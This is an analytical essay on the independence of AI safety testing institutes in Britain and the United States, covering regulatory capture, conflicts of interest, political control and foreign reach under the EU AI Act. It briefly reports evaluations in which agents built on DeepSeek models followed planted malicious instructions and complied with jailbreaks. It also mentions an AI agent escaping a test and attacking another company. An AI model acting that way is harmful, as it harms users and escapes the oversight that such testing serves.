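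- **Who controls publication?** The company may correct errors and ask the institute to remove trade secrets, but it cannot block or reword a conclusion.
- **Who pays?** The institute's budget does not depend on the companies it tests.
- **Where do staff come from, and where do they go next?** Testers have no shares in the companies they test and no job offer from them.
- **What happens after an unwelcome finding?** The institute loses nothing by reporting it, and somebody has to respond.

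### Stigler's theory of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, the classic account of regulatory capture, argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their benefit. A government can help an industry by paying subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products and fixing prices. A few large companies each have a lot to gain from this help, so they organise and offer politicians votes and money, while millions of customers each lose too little to make it worth finding out why. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

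AISI can do little to protect a developer from competition, because it cannot keep a rival's model off the market. A developer that works with it gets free expert security testing, some reassurance for customers, and an argument that Britain does not need a law. These benefits are useful, but worth much less than a protected market. Stigler's theory is a greater worry for the licensing plans, because a body that can refuse a licence can keep out newcomers.

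### Why an honest institute might soften its findings

AISI faces another pressure that involves no favours. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its operating model revolves around keeping early access to the most advanced models. Suppose its testers find a serious weakness and have to decide how bluntly to describe it in public. Let b be the extra public benefit of the blunt wording over a milder one. Let p be the extra chance that bluntness leads the developer to end access, n the number of future tests AISI would then lose, and v the public value of each test. An official who cares only about the public good should be blunt only if:

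b > p × n × v

If the extra chance is 5 per cent and 20 future tests are at stake, the right-hand side equals v. The official should then choose the milder wording unless bluntness is worth more to the public than one test. This can happen without a bribe or a threat, as long as the official thinks the developer might react badly. The calculation gives the same result at the next test, so the institute can end up publishing only mild reports even though each decision was defensible. Readers then cannot tell whether a mild report describes a safe model or a dangerous one, so the access AISI protected is worth less to them.

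The chance that a company would shut AISI out after a harsh report may be small, because doing so would look as if the company had something to hide. AISI has also published findings unwelcome to developers. Its critical evaluation of GPT-6 Astra appeared four days after news broke of the White House's request to hold back new models. But an institute that has already lost access risks less by criticizing developers, so the evaluation is weak evidence of how AISI behaves in normal times.

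AISI has sometimes disclosed less when comparing companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two systems' safeguards against biological misuse without naming the systems. Naming the weaker one could help attackers, but it would also embarrass the developer. The US centre was more open in September 2025, when it published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. This may be because it could download DeepSeek's open-weight models without permission, but competition with China is also part of the centre's job and may explain its openness equally well.

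The Tony Blair Institute argues that AISI should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its status as a "trusted, independent technical body". A legal right of access would strengthen its independence, because AISI could criticise a developer with less risk of losing access to the developer's models. Under the Commons committee's plan for a separate regulator, AISI could have that right without becoming a regulator itself.

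### Tests, publication and money

The institutes seem to choose their own tests, as US AISI and UK AISI did in their joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers still influence the choice through the access they allow. For example, an institute that has access to a model for only five days will leave out tests that take ten days.

Much less is public about who controls publication. The two institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic before it released the model, but their report does not describe any right for Anthropic to change the text. AISI withheld its biology findings, presumably to avoid helping people who want to make weapons, but outsiders cannot check whether it did so for security or as a courtesy to the company. AISI has not published its testing agreements or any rule on whether developers can review a report beforehand, ask for changes or delay it. NIST announced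 the purpose of the first American agreements in 2024 but did not disclose such terms either. More is public about the publication rights of METR and Transluce than about those of either government.

Ministers have also declined to say which companies cooperate. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament). Developers themselves often announce that AISI has tested a model, though some test results are certainly sensitive. Narayan's answer is also hard to reconcile with the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which justified creating the institute partly by the need for "publicly accountable evaluations".

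AISI is largely financially independent of developers because taxpayers fund it. However, developers have contributed to its Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers. Anthropic was among the original backers, and OpenAI joined later. Their money does not pay for AISI's tests, but it gives AISI one more reason to keep them happy. The government is also a customer of some developers. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that the government agreed in June 2026 to bring ElevenLabs' voice AI into public services. AISI had begun its partnership with the company four months earlier.

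Working jointly with developers also makes it harder for an institute to be independent. AISI says its work on safeguards is meant both to inform governments about risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. A tester who has spent months helping OpenAI improve a safeguard is partly judging their own work when they report on it. Accountants call this a self-review threat, and usually deal with it by giving the advice and the audit to different people. AISI has published no rule that separates the two jobs.

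Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers then fixed before release (Parallel Parliament). These were mostly flaws that the developers also had reason to fix. There is no public record of AISI advising a developer against releasing a model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has done so or how the developer responded. No law requires a developer to respond to such advice.

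### Recruitment, shareholdings and later jobs

Several of AISI's leaders came from the companies it tests. The institute says Jade Leung previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and that its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The American centre's first head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, also worked at OpenAI before joining. Neither institute has published how many of its staff came from developers or how many have left to join one.

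Such a background can affect judgement even without a conflict of interest. In 2014 the law professor James Kwak described "cultural capture", in which regulators come to see problems as the industry does because they share a background with its people, admire them and meet them often. It is hard to detect because the regulators sincerely believe what they say and may be right.

Shareholdings are easier to check, and the rules for AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, are fairly strict. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists four investments within the institute's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from the fourth. The sale price was their value in June 2023, when he took the job, so he could not profit from any later rise. He also agreed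 to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share non-public information with his outside businesses.

Hogarth remained a partner at the investment firm Plural but agreed not to take part in the firm's decisions about companies within the institute's scope. The register was last updated in February 2025 and covers a term that ended in December 2025.

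Almost nothing is public about the interests of ordinary testers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Registers of interest in DSIT* (2024) covers ministerial appointees and members of boards and committees, but not employees. Civil servants have to tell their department about shareholdings that their work could affect, but the department does not normally publish what they declare. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, an advert for people who would test unreleased models, mentions secondments, security checks and the Civil Service Code. It does not mention shares in AI companies or limits on later jobs, and AISI has published no policy on either. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, and recruits who worked for one may still own them.

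American federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter that affects their own financial interests, unless they have a waiver or exemption. Financial disclosures by officials below the senior ranks are usually confidential, so outsiders cannot check how the rule works at the testing centre.

Freedom-of-information requests have not filled the gap in what is publicly known about conflicts of interest in Britain. The UK government warned one AI adviser, in the terms of appointment, that it could disclose information about conflicts under the Freedom of Information Act. But when someone asked about Matt Clifford, an investor who had led a review of AI policy, the government withheld the value of shareholdings and the names of less senior officials as personal data. It also said it had no record of the total number of conflicts it had identified. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s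 top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reports that Clifford held shares directly in 43 companies and had been appointed to AISI's board.

Clifford's next job became the best-documented test of British rules on such moves. He had helped build the taskforce that became AISI, and he chaired the research agency ARIA. In early September 2026 he joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to stay at ARIA, which licenses Anthropic's technology. The business department had reviewed the arrangement and agreed that he would step back from ARIA business where a conflict could arise. Five days after joining Anthropic, and after criticism from MPs, he announced that he would leave ARIA. The Next Web notes that nobody has alleged impropriety.

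The case shows that a department can approve safeguards and Parliament can find them unconvincing within days. It concerned ARIA, so it does not show that AISI favoured Anthropic. Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan for the House of Commons science committee, asking whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Byrne asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public roles and technology companies.

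Under the general rules, some civil servants need permission to take a new job soon after they leave, and their own department decides most cases. A short waiting period might be enough to protect companies' secrets. In the UK government's *Advice letter Michelle Donelan advisor Fullbrook Strategies*, officials considered what commercially sensitive information a former technology secretary might have. They noted that AI had moved on significantly in the nine months since she left office. A tester's knowledge of an unreleased model probably goes out of date even faster. A waiting period would do less to stop a tester from going easy on a company in the hope of working there one day.

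### The argument that only insiders can do the tests

Strict separation from developers could leave AISI unable to test models well. Much of the knowledge of how to train frontier models, remove their safeguards and get the best performance from them exists only inside a few companies. A rule against hiring anyone who had worked for a leading developer in the past five years would probably have kept out both Leung and Irving.

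The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) supports this argument. In 2024 AISI told the commission, which regulates civil service hiring, that it could not find the skills it needed across government. Its candidates were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The commission let AISI fill some posts without open competition, as long as it held several interviews and reported on its appointments.

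The commission describes such exceptions as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period. People on fixed terms soon need another job, and developers are the obvious employers for people with these skills. Using fixed terms to bring in expertise therefore increases the risk from staff later working for developers.

AISI can hire from developers without letting a former OpenAI employee assess OpenAI's models. That person could work on Google's models for the first year, but would have to sell any OpenAI shares first, because a shareholder in one company may gain from a harsh report on its rival. These restrictions would reduce AISI's flexibility somewhat, but much less than a ban on hiring from developers would.

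### What studies of bank examiners found

Resident bank examiners, to whom Anthropic compares METR's staff, face the same problem as AISI because they need close contact with the companies they judge. They work for the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the Treasury. They rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure) and keep the rating confidential.

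US bank regulators have stricter conflict-of-interest rules than any that AISI has published for its testers. Federal Reserve examiners may not own shares in banks. A 2004 law bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave the government, from taking pay from a bank they were recently in charge of examining. The agencies also move examiners between banks every few years.

These rules did not stop supervisors from deferring to banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's 2009 report described supervisors who had deferred too much to the banks, even though the banks could not lawfully deny them access. A British access law would therefore remove one reason for AISI to soften its findings, but probably not all of them.

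Statistical studies give a better idea of what makes examiners lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compares federal and state examiners, who by rule take turns at the same banks. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, and banks failed more often where state examiners were more lenient than federal ones. The paper attributes the difference to state examiners' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, their smaller resources. It finds no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking.

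Closeness between regulators and the firms they oversee also has benefits. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that when a federal bank regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised took on more debt and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby. This supports the argument for keeping testers close to developers, but the study concerns physical distance and does not show that examiners should come from banks.

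The evidence is mixed on whether regulators favour firms that might later hire them. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that more bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict, which suggests that banks hired them more for their knowledge of the rules than for past favours. But in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. AISI's testers may resemble the patent examiners more closely, because they also make many small judgements that few outsiders can check.

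Having to publish their decisions seems to change how regulators behave. From 1989, American bank regulators had to publish their formal enforcement orders. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) found that the regulators then issued more orders and intervened sooner. If the same held for AI, requiring AISI to publish its main conclusions would make it harder for the institute to be lenient with developers unnoticed.

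### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The best experiment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to have their pollution audited but chose and paid the auditors themselves. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes together, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

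AISI already meets the payment condition. But a developer that decides whether AISI may test its model has some of the power the factories had when they chose their auditors.

| Safeguard | Evidence from other fields | Position at AISI |
|---|---|---|
| The company neither chooses nor pays the tester | Strong, but tested together with other changes | Public funding; the developer decides whether to give access |
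| A second team repeats some tests | Strong, from Gujarat and from bank examiners who take turns | Joint tests with the US centre from 2024, but no published rule |
| Compulsory publication | Moderate, from bank enforcement orders | No duty to publish |
| Waiting period before joining a tested company | Mixed | General civil service rules; no published rule for testers |
| Sale of shares in tested companies | Little direct evidence, but cheap | Published terms for the chair only |
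| Ban on hiring from developers | None in its favour, and it would cost expertise | None |

AISI could make some of these changes without a new law. It could publish its standard terms with developers, including any right they have to review its reports. It could also publish how many of its testers hold shares in each developer and how many have left to join one, without naming anyone. Repeat testing would be harder, because the second team would need the same depth of access as the first, and in Britain the developer would have to agree to that too.

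## Whether the institutes can be independent of their governments

Public funding keeps an institute from depending on the companies it tests, but it also lets a government choose the institute's leaders and decide what it studies and publishes. Ministers may dislike a finding because it embarrasses a national champion, gives a foreign government grounds to regulate, or contradicts what they have told voters. The American centre is the best case to study, because it has been renamed twice since 2025 and had three heads between April and July 2026.

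### Two new names for the US centre

The US AI Safety Institute had begun to change direction by March 2025, when Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's outside research partners, and had asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". In June, NIST (2025) announced that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, would reform the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under President Trump's direction. Lutnick said that censorship and regulation had long been imposed in the name of national security, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

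The new remit made the centre the industry's main point of contact in government and gave it a diplomatic job. Its current tasks, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This can conflict with its testing work, because if the centre found a serious fault in an American model, a European regulator could cite the finding as a reason to restrict the model.

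Even so, some people who worry about AI risks liked the new remit. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised its attention to security flaws and to risks from American and foreign models, and asked lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority. The centre also kept testing whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons.

The second change, in the autumn of 2026, was mostly in vocabulary. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the phrase "super intelligence" as part of an effort by Trump and technology executives to improve AI's image. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the whole federal government then adopted the phrase. The wording of the tasks listed in 2025 by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, is almost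 unchanged, except that "SI" replaces "AI".

A new label is less serious than a new remit, but it is a little awkward for a body whose job is measurement. The centre now has to call every system it tests a form of super intelligence before measuring it, and Terrill reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, to lead the centre and removed him within days. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over that month and resigned in July. Since then Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has also been the centre's acting director.

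Officials announced some of these events publicly, but the evidence for others is weaker because it comes from anonymous sources.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | New name and remit | Commerce Department, on the record |
| April 2026 | Director hired and fired within days | Associated Press, stated as fact |
| About April 2026 | Lutnick invites two White House officials to help run the centre | One unnamed Commerce official, through The Information |
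| July 2026 | Fall resigns and Raman becomes acting director | Commerce Department, with a named spokesperson |
| August 2026 | Congress asks why reports have stopped | Associated Press, stated as fact |
| By 12 October 2026 | Second new name | NIST, on the record |
| October 2026 | Plan to move three senior officials to the White House | One unnamed White House official, through The Information |
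| By November 2026 | Staff asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials, through the Associated Press |

Fall's departure may have had little to do with politics. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, cites an unnamed official who said everyone had understood the appointment as temporary from the start. Officials have reason to play down a resignation, but the remark could well be true. The long vacancy is harder to explain. In July, Commerce officials expected to name a director within weeks, but the post was still empty in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, notes that the vacancy came while Washington was rethinking how to police frontier models.

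Burns's removal is the more worrying event for independence. Whatever the reason, anyone who takes the job will know that they can lose it within a week. Raman, the acting director, is also in a weak position, with the rest of NIST to run and its budget to protect.

The Information and the Associated Press, using different sources, both reported White House involvement. According to Reuters's summary of The Information's story, Lutnick extended the invitation to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The three officials whom the administration planned to move would report to them. The former officials who spoke to the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, a request to report informally. The two accounts don't confirm each other's details, but both describe the White House taking a direct part in running the centre. One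 of The Information's sources worked at the White House and defended the plan, so critics are unlikely to have invented it.

### What the centre stopped publishing

The Associated Press report, carried by ABC News, that the centre has stopped publishing its research is too strong if taken literally. NIST's list of publications includes an item on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, and joint work with AISI from the summer. Under its newest name, the centre has issued advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. It is collecting comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks.

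Congress asked specifically about the reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing. In 2024 the centre's predecessor published detailed results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since the centre's remit changed in 2025, its published assessments of single models have mostly covered Chinese ones. The public can therefore find out how easy it is to jailbreak a DeepSeek model, but has much less official information about the American models that most Americans use.

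Secrecy may partly explain the centre's silence about its results on American models. According to NIST, the agreements the centre signed with developers in May 2026 allow testing in classified settings. The White House testing framework is also unpublished. But a centre that publishes its criticism of foreign models and keeps its results on American ones private will look partisan, even if every test is sound.

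### The case for moving closer to the White House

The centre's defenders see distance from the White House as its main problem. It has a small budget and no permanent head, and the executive order that set up the government's review of frontier models does not mention it. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official quoted by The Information said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to the decisions.

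Closeness to government has some advantages. A test result is of little use if it reaches decision-makers after they have decided, and a director who sees Cairncross every day can correct a mistaken idea before it becomes policy. In Britain, Burnham read the AISI directors' November warning aloud to MPs the day after they wrote it, a hearing that a research unit deep inside a department would rarely get.

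Funding is a weaker argument for having the centre's staff report to the president's advisers, because Congress sets the centre's budget and the White House can only ask for more. OpenAI had urged policymakers to increase the centre's funding and support without suggesting that reporting line.

An institute can also influence its government without being controlled by it. Before anyone proposed moving the centre's leaders, experts from other agencies could join its tests and comment through the TRAINS Taskforce, so its findings could reach the rest of the government. During the Covid pandemic, the scientists on Britain's emergency advisory group, SAGE, advised ministers directly, and the government at first kept the minutes secret. It began publishing them in May 2020, and ministers continued to consult the group. An adviser can work closely with ministers as long as outsiders can later compare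 the advice with what the government did.

The AISI letter is public, so anyone can check which passages Burnham left out, but nobody outside the American government can make that comparison for what CAISI's staff tell Kratsios and Cairncross.

### What the DeepSeek evaluation measured

The centre's work on DeepSeek gives outsiders a chance to look for political influence in the results themselves. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three of the Chinese company's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Its main findings all favoured the American models:

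- **Ability.** The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20 per cent more tasks.
- **Cost.** One American model cost 35 per cent less on average to reach a similar level of performance.
- **Hijacking.** Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.
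- **Jailbreaks.** That model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under a common attack, against 8 per cent for the American models.
- **Propaganda.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The choice of subject was political, since Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered the centre to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them. In the press release, Lutnick credited the plan, said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Three days later, Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that the findings could help members of Congress who wanted to ban DeepSeek from government devices. One of them, the Republican Darin LaHood, said he hoped the findings would help.

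### Critics and defenders of the comparison

Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the report a political hit piece. Hartford has a stake in the argument as a maker of uncensored open models, but several of the objections deserve an answer.

Hartford's best point is that DeepSeek's own app sends users' data to servers in China, while running the downloaded weights at home sends nothing to anyone. The centre's announcement warned of a risk to national security and also reported that downloads had risen nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. A reader could easily have concluded that the downloaded files were spying on people, and the centre had no evidence of that.

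He also complains that the centre never tested American models for American bias. He is right, and the omission limits what can be concluded from the propaganda figure. A model trained mostly on American text may repeat the American government's misleading claims, and a test for Chinese claims alone will miss them. The centre's remit is to assess foreign influence, though, and the figure does measure that.

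His other objections are weaker. He writes that the centre compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was among the four American ones. It would still have been better to include models from Meta or Mistral. He also writes that the centre gave no method for its cost figures, but an appendix to the full report explains how the centre counted the text each model processed. Tom's Hardware noted that the tests left out DeepSeek's newer V3.2, but that model had come out only a day before the report.

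The jailbreak result matters less than the hijacking result because a criminal who runs any open-weight model on their own computer can remove its safeguards and doesn't need a jailbreak. Hijacking harms an honest user, who may never notice the planted instruction.

Defenders mostly accepted the findings and used them to argue for policy. FDD's *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), from a think tank that takes a hard line on China, said the United States was winning "for now" and noted that the two countries' models were nearly level in science and mathematics. An August 2026 article in Just Security cited the centre's five reports on Chinese models since January 2025 as evidence of serious security flaws and called for direct action against China's developers.

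### Whether the later evaluations were fairer

Later reports include results favourable to Chinese models, which one would not expect if politics had dictated the findings. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, found that the model was cheaper than the most comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the cost finding of 2025. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model only a few months older, and apparently harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. The centre published this assessment in July, when politicians in Washington were already nervous about Chinese progress.

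The method of the V4 report was also careful. The centre used DeepSeek's recommended settings and first reproduced one of the company's own published scores, to make sure that its software was not holding the model back. It then treated the models like students in an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

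A model succeeds half the time at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The centre converted abilities to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 has odds of about 12.5 to 1, or a 93 per cent chance.

How large the gap looks depends heavily on the choice of tests:

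| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Who built or holds the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% | Public |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% | Public |
| Software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% | Public |
| Software (PortBench) | 78% | 44% | The US centre, unpublished |
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% | The US centre, from public challenges |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% | ARC Prize Foundation, partly secret |

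Two of the three large gaps come from tests the centre built. Hartford objected to such tests in 2025 because nobody outside could repeat them. But there is a good reason to keep test questions private, since a developer may train on public ones, deliberately or by accident, and inflate the model's score. ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to an independent foundation, shows a gap of about the same size, so the result does not depend on the centre's tests alone. The V4 hacking score is less certain than the others because the centre estimated it from a sample of the tasks.

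The centre also committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. It put V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own paper puts the lag at three to six months, and the Council on Foreign Relations cites estimates of about seven. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, take the centre's chart to mean that the gap is growing, and the council thinks it may be. The centre's figure is therefore at the high end but not far from the others.

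The measurements look honest, but political control is visible in the choice of what to measure and in how the results were presented. The president chose whose models the centre would examine in public, and its remit covered Chinese propaganda and no other kind. Lutnick then framed the findings for the public. The British government's press release about AISI's 40-fold figure is a milder example of such framing.

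### Britain's change from safety to security

Britain changed its institute's name four months before the United States did. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team, working with the Home Office, would study how criminals use AI to commit fraud and make images of child abuse.

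Kyle presented this as a sharper focus on the same work, and it largely was. AISI had spent most of its first year on weapons, hacking and safeguards. It still studies some effects on society, including those of artificial voices. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had explicitly excluded bias from AISI's scope, and worried that other harms to the public would go unexamined.

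There is a fair argument for the narrower remit, because AISI has only a little over a hundred technical staff and few other British bodies could test whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent. Britain's equality and data protection regulators also already deal with discrimination. But they rarely see frontier models before release, so a bias that AISI could have caught early may now go unnoticed until employers or councils have begun to use the product.

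Kyle did not need a vote in Parliament to drop two subjects, and Burnham did not need one to move AISI into his own office. AISI's staff are civil servants, who must be impartial but must also carry out the policy of the government of the day. No statute gives its directors the right to publish something a minister would rather withhold. They have still published uncomfortable material, including the November letter and a detailed account of their own testing accident. That is good evidence about the present directors and ministers, but little evidence of how AISI would fare under a prime minister who disliked its conclusions.

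### Findings that nobody looks for

A government that suppresses an institute's report risks a leak. Dropping the subject from the institute's remit is safer for the government. There is then no report to leak, no official has to lie, and the staff who cared about the subject gradually leave for other jobs.

The public may also mistake silence for reassurance. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has a certain fault, and that a test would catch the fault four times out of five without false alarms. After a clean test, the chance that the fault is there falls to:

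(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%

If the institute stops running the test, the chance remains 20 per cent. But a reader who sees no warning and does not know that the remit has changed will still believe it is 5 per cent. The institute's good reputation makes this worse, because people have learned to take its silence seriously.

The American centre's remit is to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and this wording creates a subtler version of the problem. It keeps staff from spending time on far-fetched risks, which is sensible with so small a budget, but risks become demonstrable through testing. Before July 2026, many people would have called it speculative that an AI agent might escape a test and attack another company, and a centre that kept strictly to proven dangers would have had no reason to look for it.

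Ministers can change an institute's remit, but the institute can reduce the damage with little effort by listing in each report the risks it did not test for and the date it last tested for each. Readers could then tell whether a report leaves out a risk because the institute found no problem or because it did not test for it.

### What legal safeguards would have prevented

Other public bodies have faced the same pressure, and legislatures have tried at least four ways to protect them.

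A fixed term does little to protect the head of an institute unless the law also limits dismissal. The American commissioner of labor statistics serves a four-year term, but in August 2025 President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after her bureau published weak employment figures. Congress could allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, but the Supreme Court has restricted such protection. It ruled in 2020 that the president must be able to remove the single head of an agency with substantial executive power. That ruling may not cover an institute that only tests and publishes, but this will remain uncertain until a court decides.

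A duty to publish means the minister no longer decides whether findings are released. The Energy Information Administration is part of the US Department of Energy, much as the testing centre is part of Commerce. Under a 1977 law, its head doesn't need any other official's approval for the substance of its technical reports. An AI institute would need an exception for dangerous details, which it could send to a committee of legislators in a secret annex.

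A separate budget makes it harder for a department to underfund an institute whose findings are inconvenient. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, sends its budget request to Congress and the president at the same time. Legislators can see how much the board requested before any White House cuts.

Reporting to the legislature makes an institute accountable to a body other than the government. The head of Britain's National Audit Office is an officer of the House of Commons, serves a single ten-year term and can lose the job only after a vote of both Houses. AISI does not need that much protection to advise ministers, but Parliament could require its directors to report each year on what they tested, what they stopped testing and who asked them to stop.

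| Event | Fixed term, dismissal only for cause | Duty to publish | Separate budget | Reports to the legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British and American changes of remit, 2025 | No | No | No | No, but ministers would have had to explain them |
| Burns's removal | Yes, unless there was cause | No | No | No |
| Fall's resignation | No | No | No | No |
| Missing reports, 2026 | No | Yes, for tests already done | No | Partly, through earlier questions |
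| Second American name | No | No | No | No |
| Informal reporting to the White House | Unlikely | No, but altered findings would be easier to spot | Unlikely | No, but Congress could have learned of it sooner |

A separate budget would not have prevented any of these events, but it would have weakened the argument that the centre must move closer to the president to get money. None of the four could have prevented Fall's resignation, because the law cannot make a director stay, although Congress could set a deadline for appointing a successor.

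The biggest gap, in the first row, is that none of the four safeguards stops a government from changing what an institute studies. To prevent that, the legislature has to write the subjects into law, in terms broad enough to cover new dangers. Representative Obernolte's bill would give the American centre a legal basis, but the centre's independence would depend on how firmly the bill fixes the centre's tasks and whether it protects the director. In Britain, an act listing AISI's duties would have forced Kyle to ask Parliament before dropping bias as a subject.

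Informal pressure is the hardest kind to legislate against. No statute can stop a presidential adviser from telephoning a scientist, and some of those calls will be useful. A law could require the institute to record any request from a politician or adviser to change, delay or drop a finding, and to give that record to a legislative committee. This would not harm an adviser who had a good reason for the request.

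## Whether a national law can reach foreign developers

Congress can protect its institute by law and also regulate most of the companies the institute tests, which few other legislatures can do. Britain's Parliament can set conditions for any product sold in Britain, wherever its maker is based, but it has far less power over a model that a company in California has finished but does not yet sell in Britain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models, but it is only partly right to describe them as outside Britain's jurisdictional reach.

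A law that covers a foreign company gives a country leverage only if the company would lose more by refusing than by complying. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users and requires large foreign providers to appoint a representative in the country. But it gives South Korea little leverage, because its highest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in every 13 seconds. The EU's AI Act has much larger penalties, and the EU is a much larger market.

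### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

The Act applies to providers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether they are based in the EU or in a third country, according to the unofficial copy on Springlex. The Commission can proceed in four steps:

1. It can request the documents that providers have to keep, and any other information it needs to check that they comply. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online text, each request must give a legal basis, a purpose, a deadline and the fines for a misleading answer.
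2. If that information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, which are dangers large enough to matter to the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work.
3. Under *Article 93*, it can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw or recall it.
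4. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider can be fined solely for refusing a European Commission request to supply documents, give access or take a measure. Providers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with companies as its officials' first choice, with the powers held in reserve.

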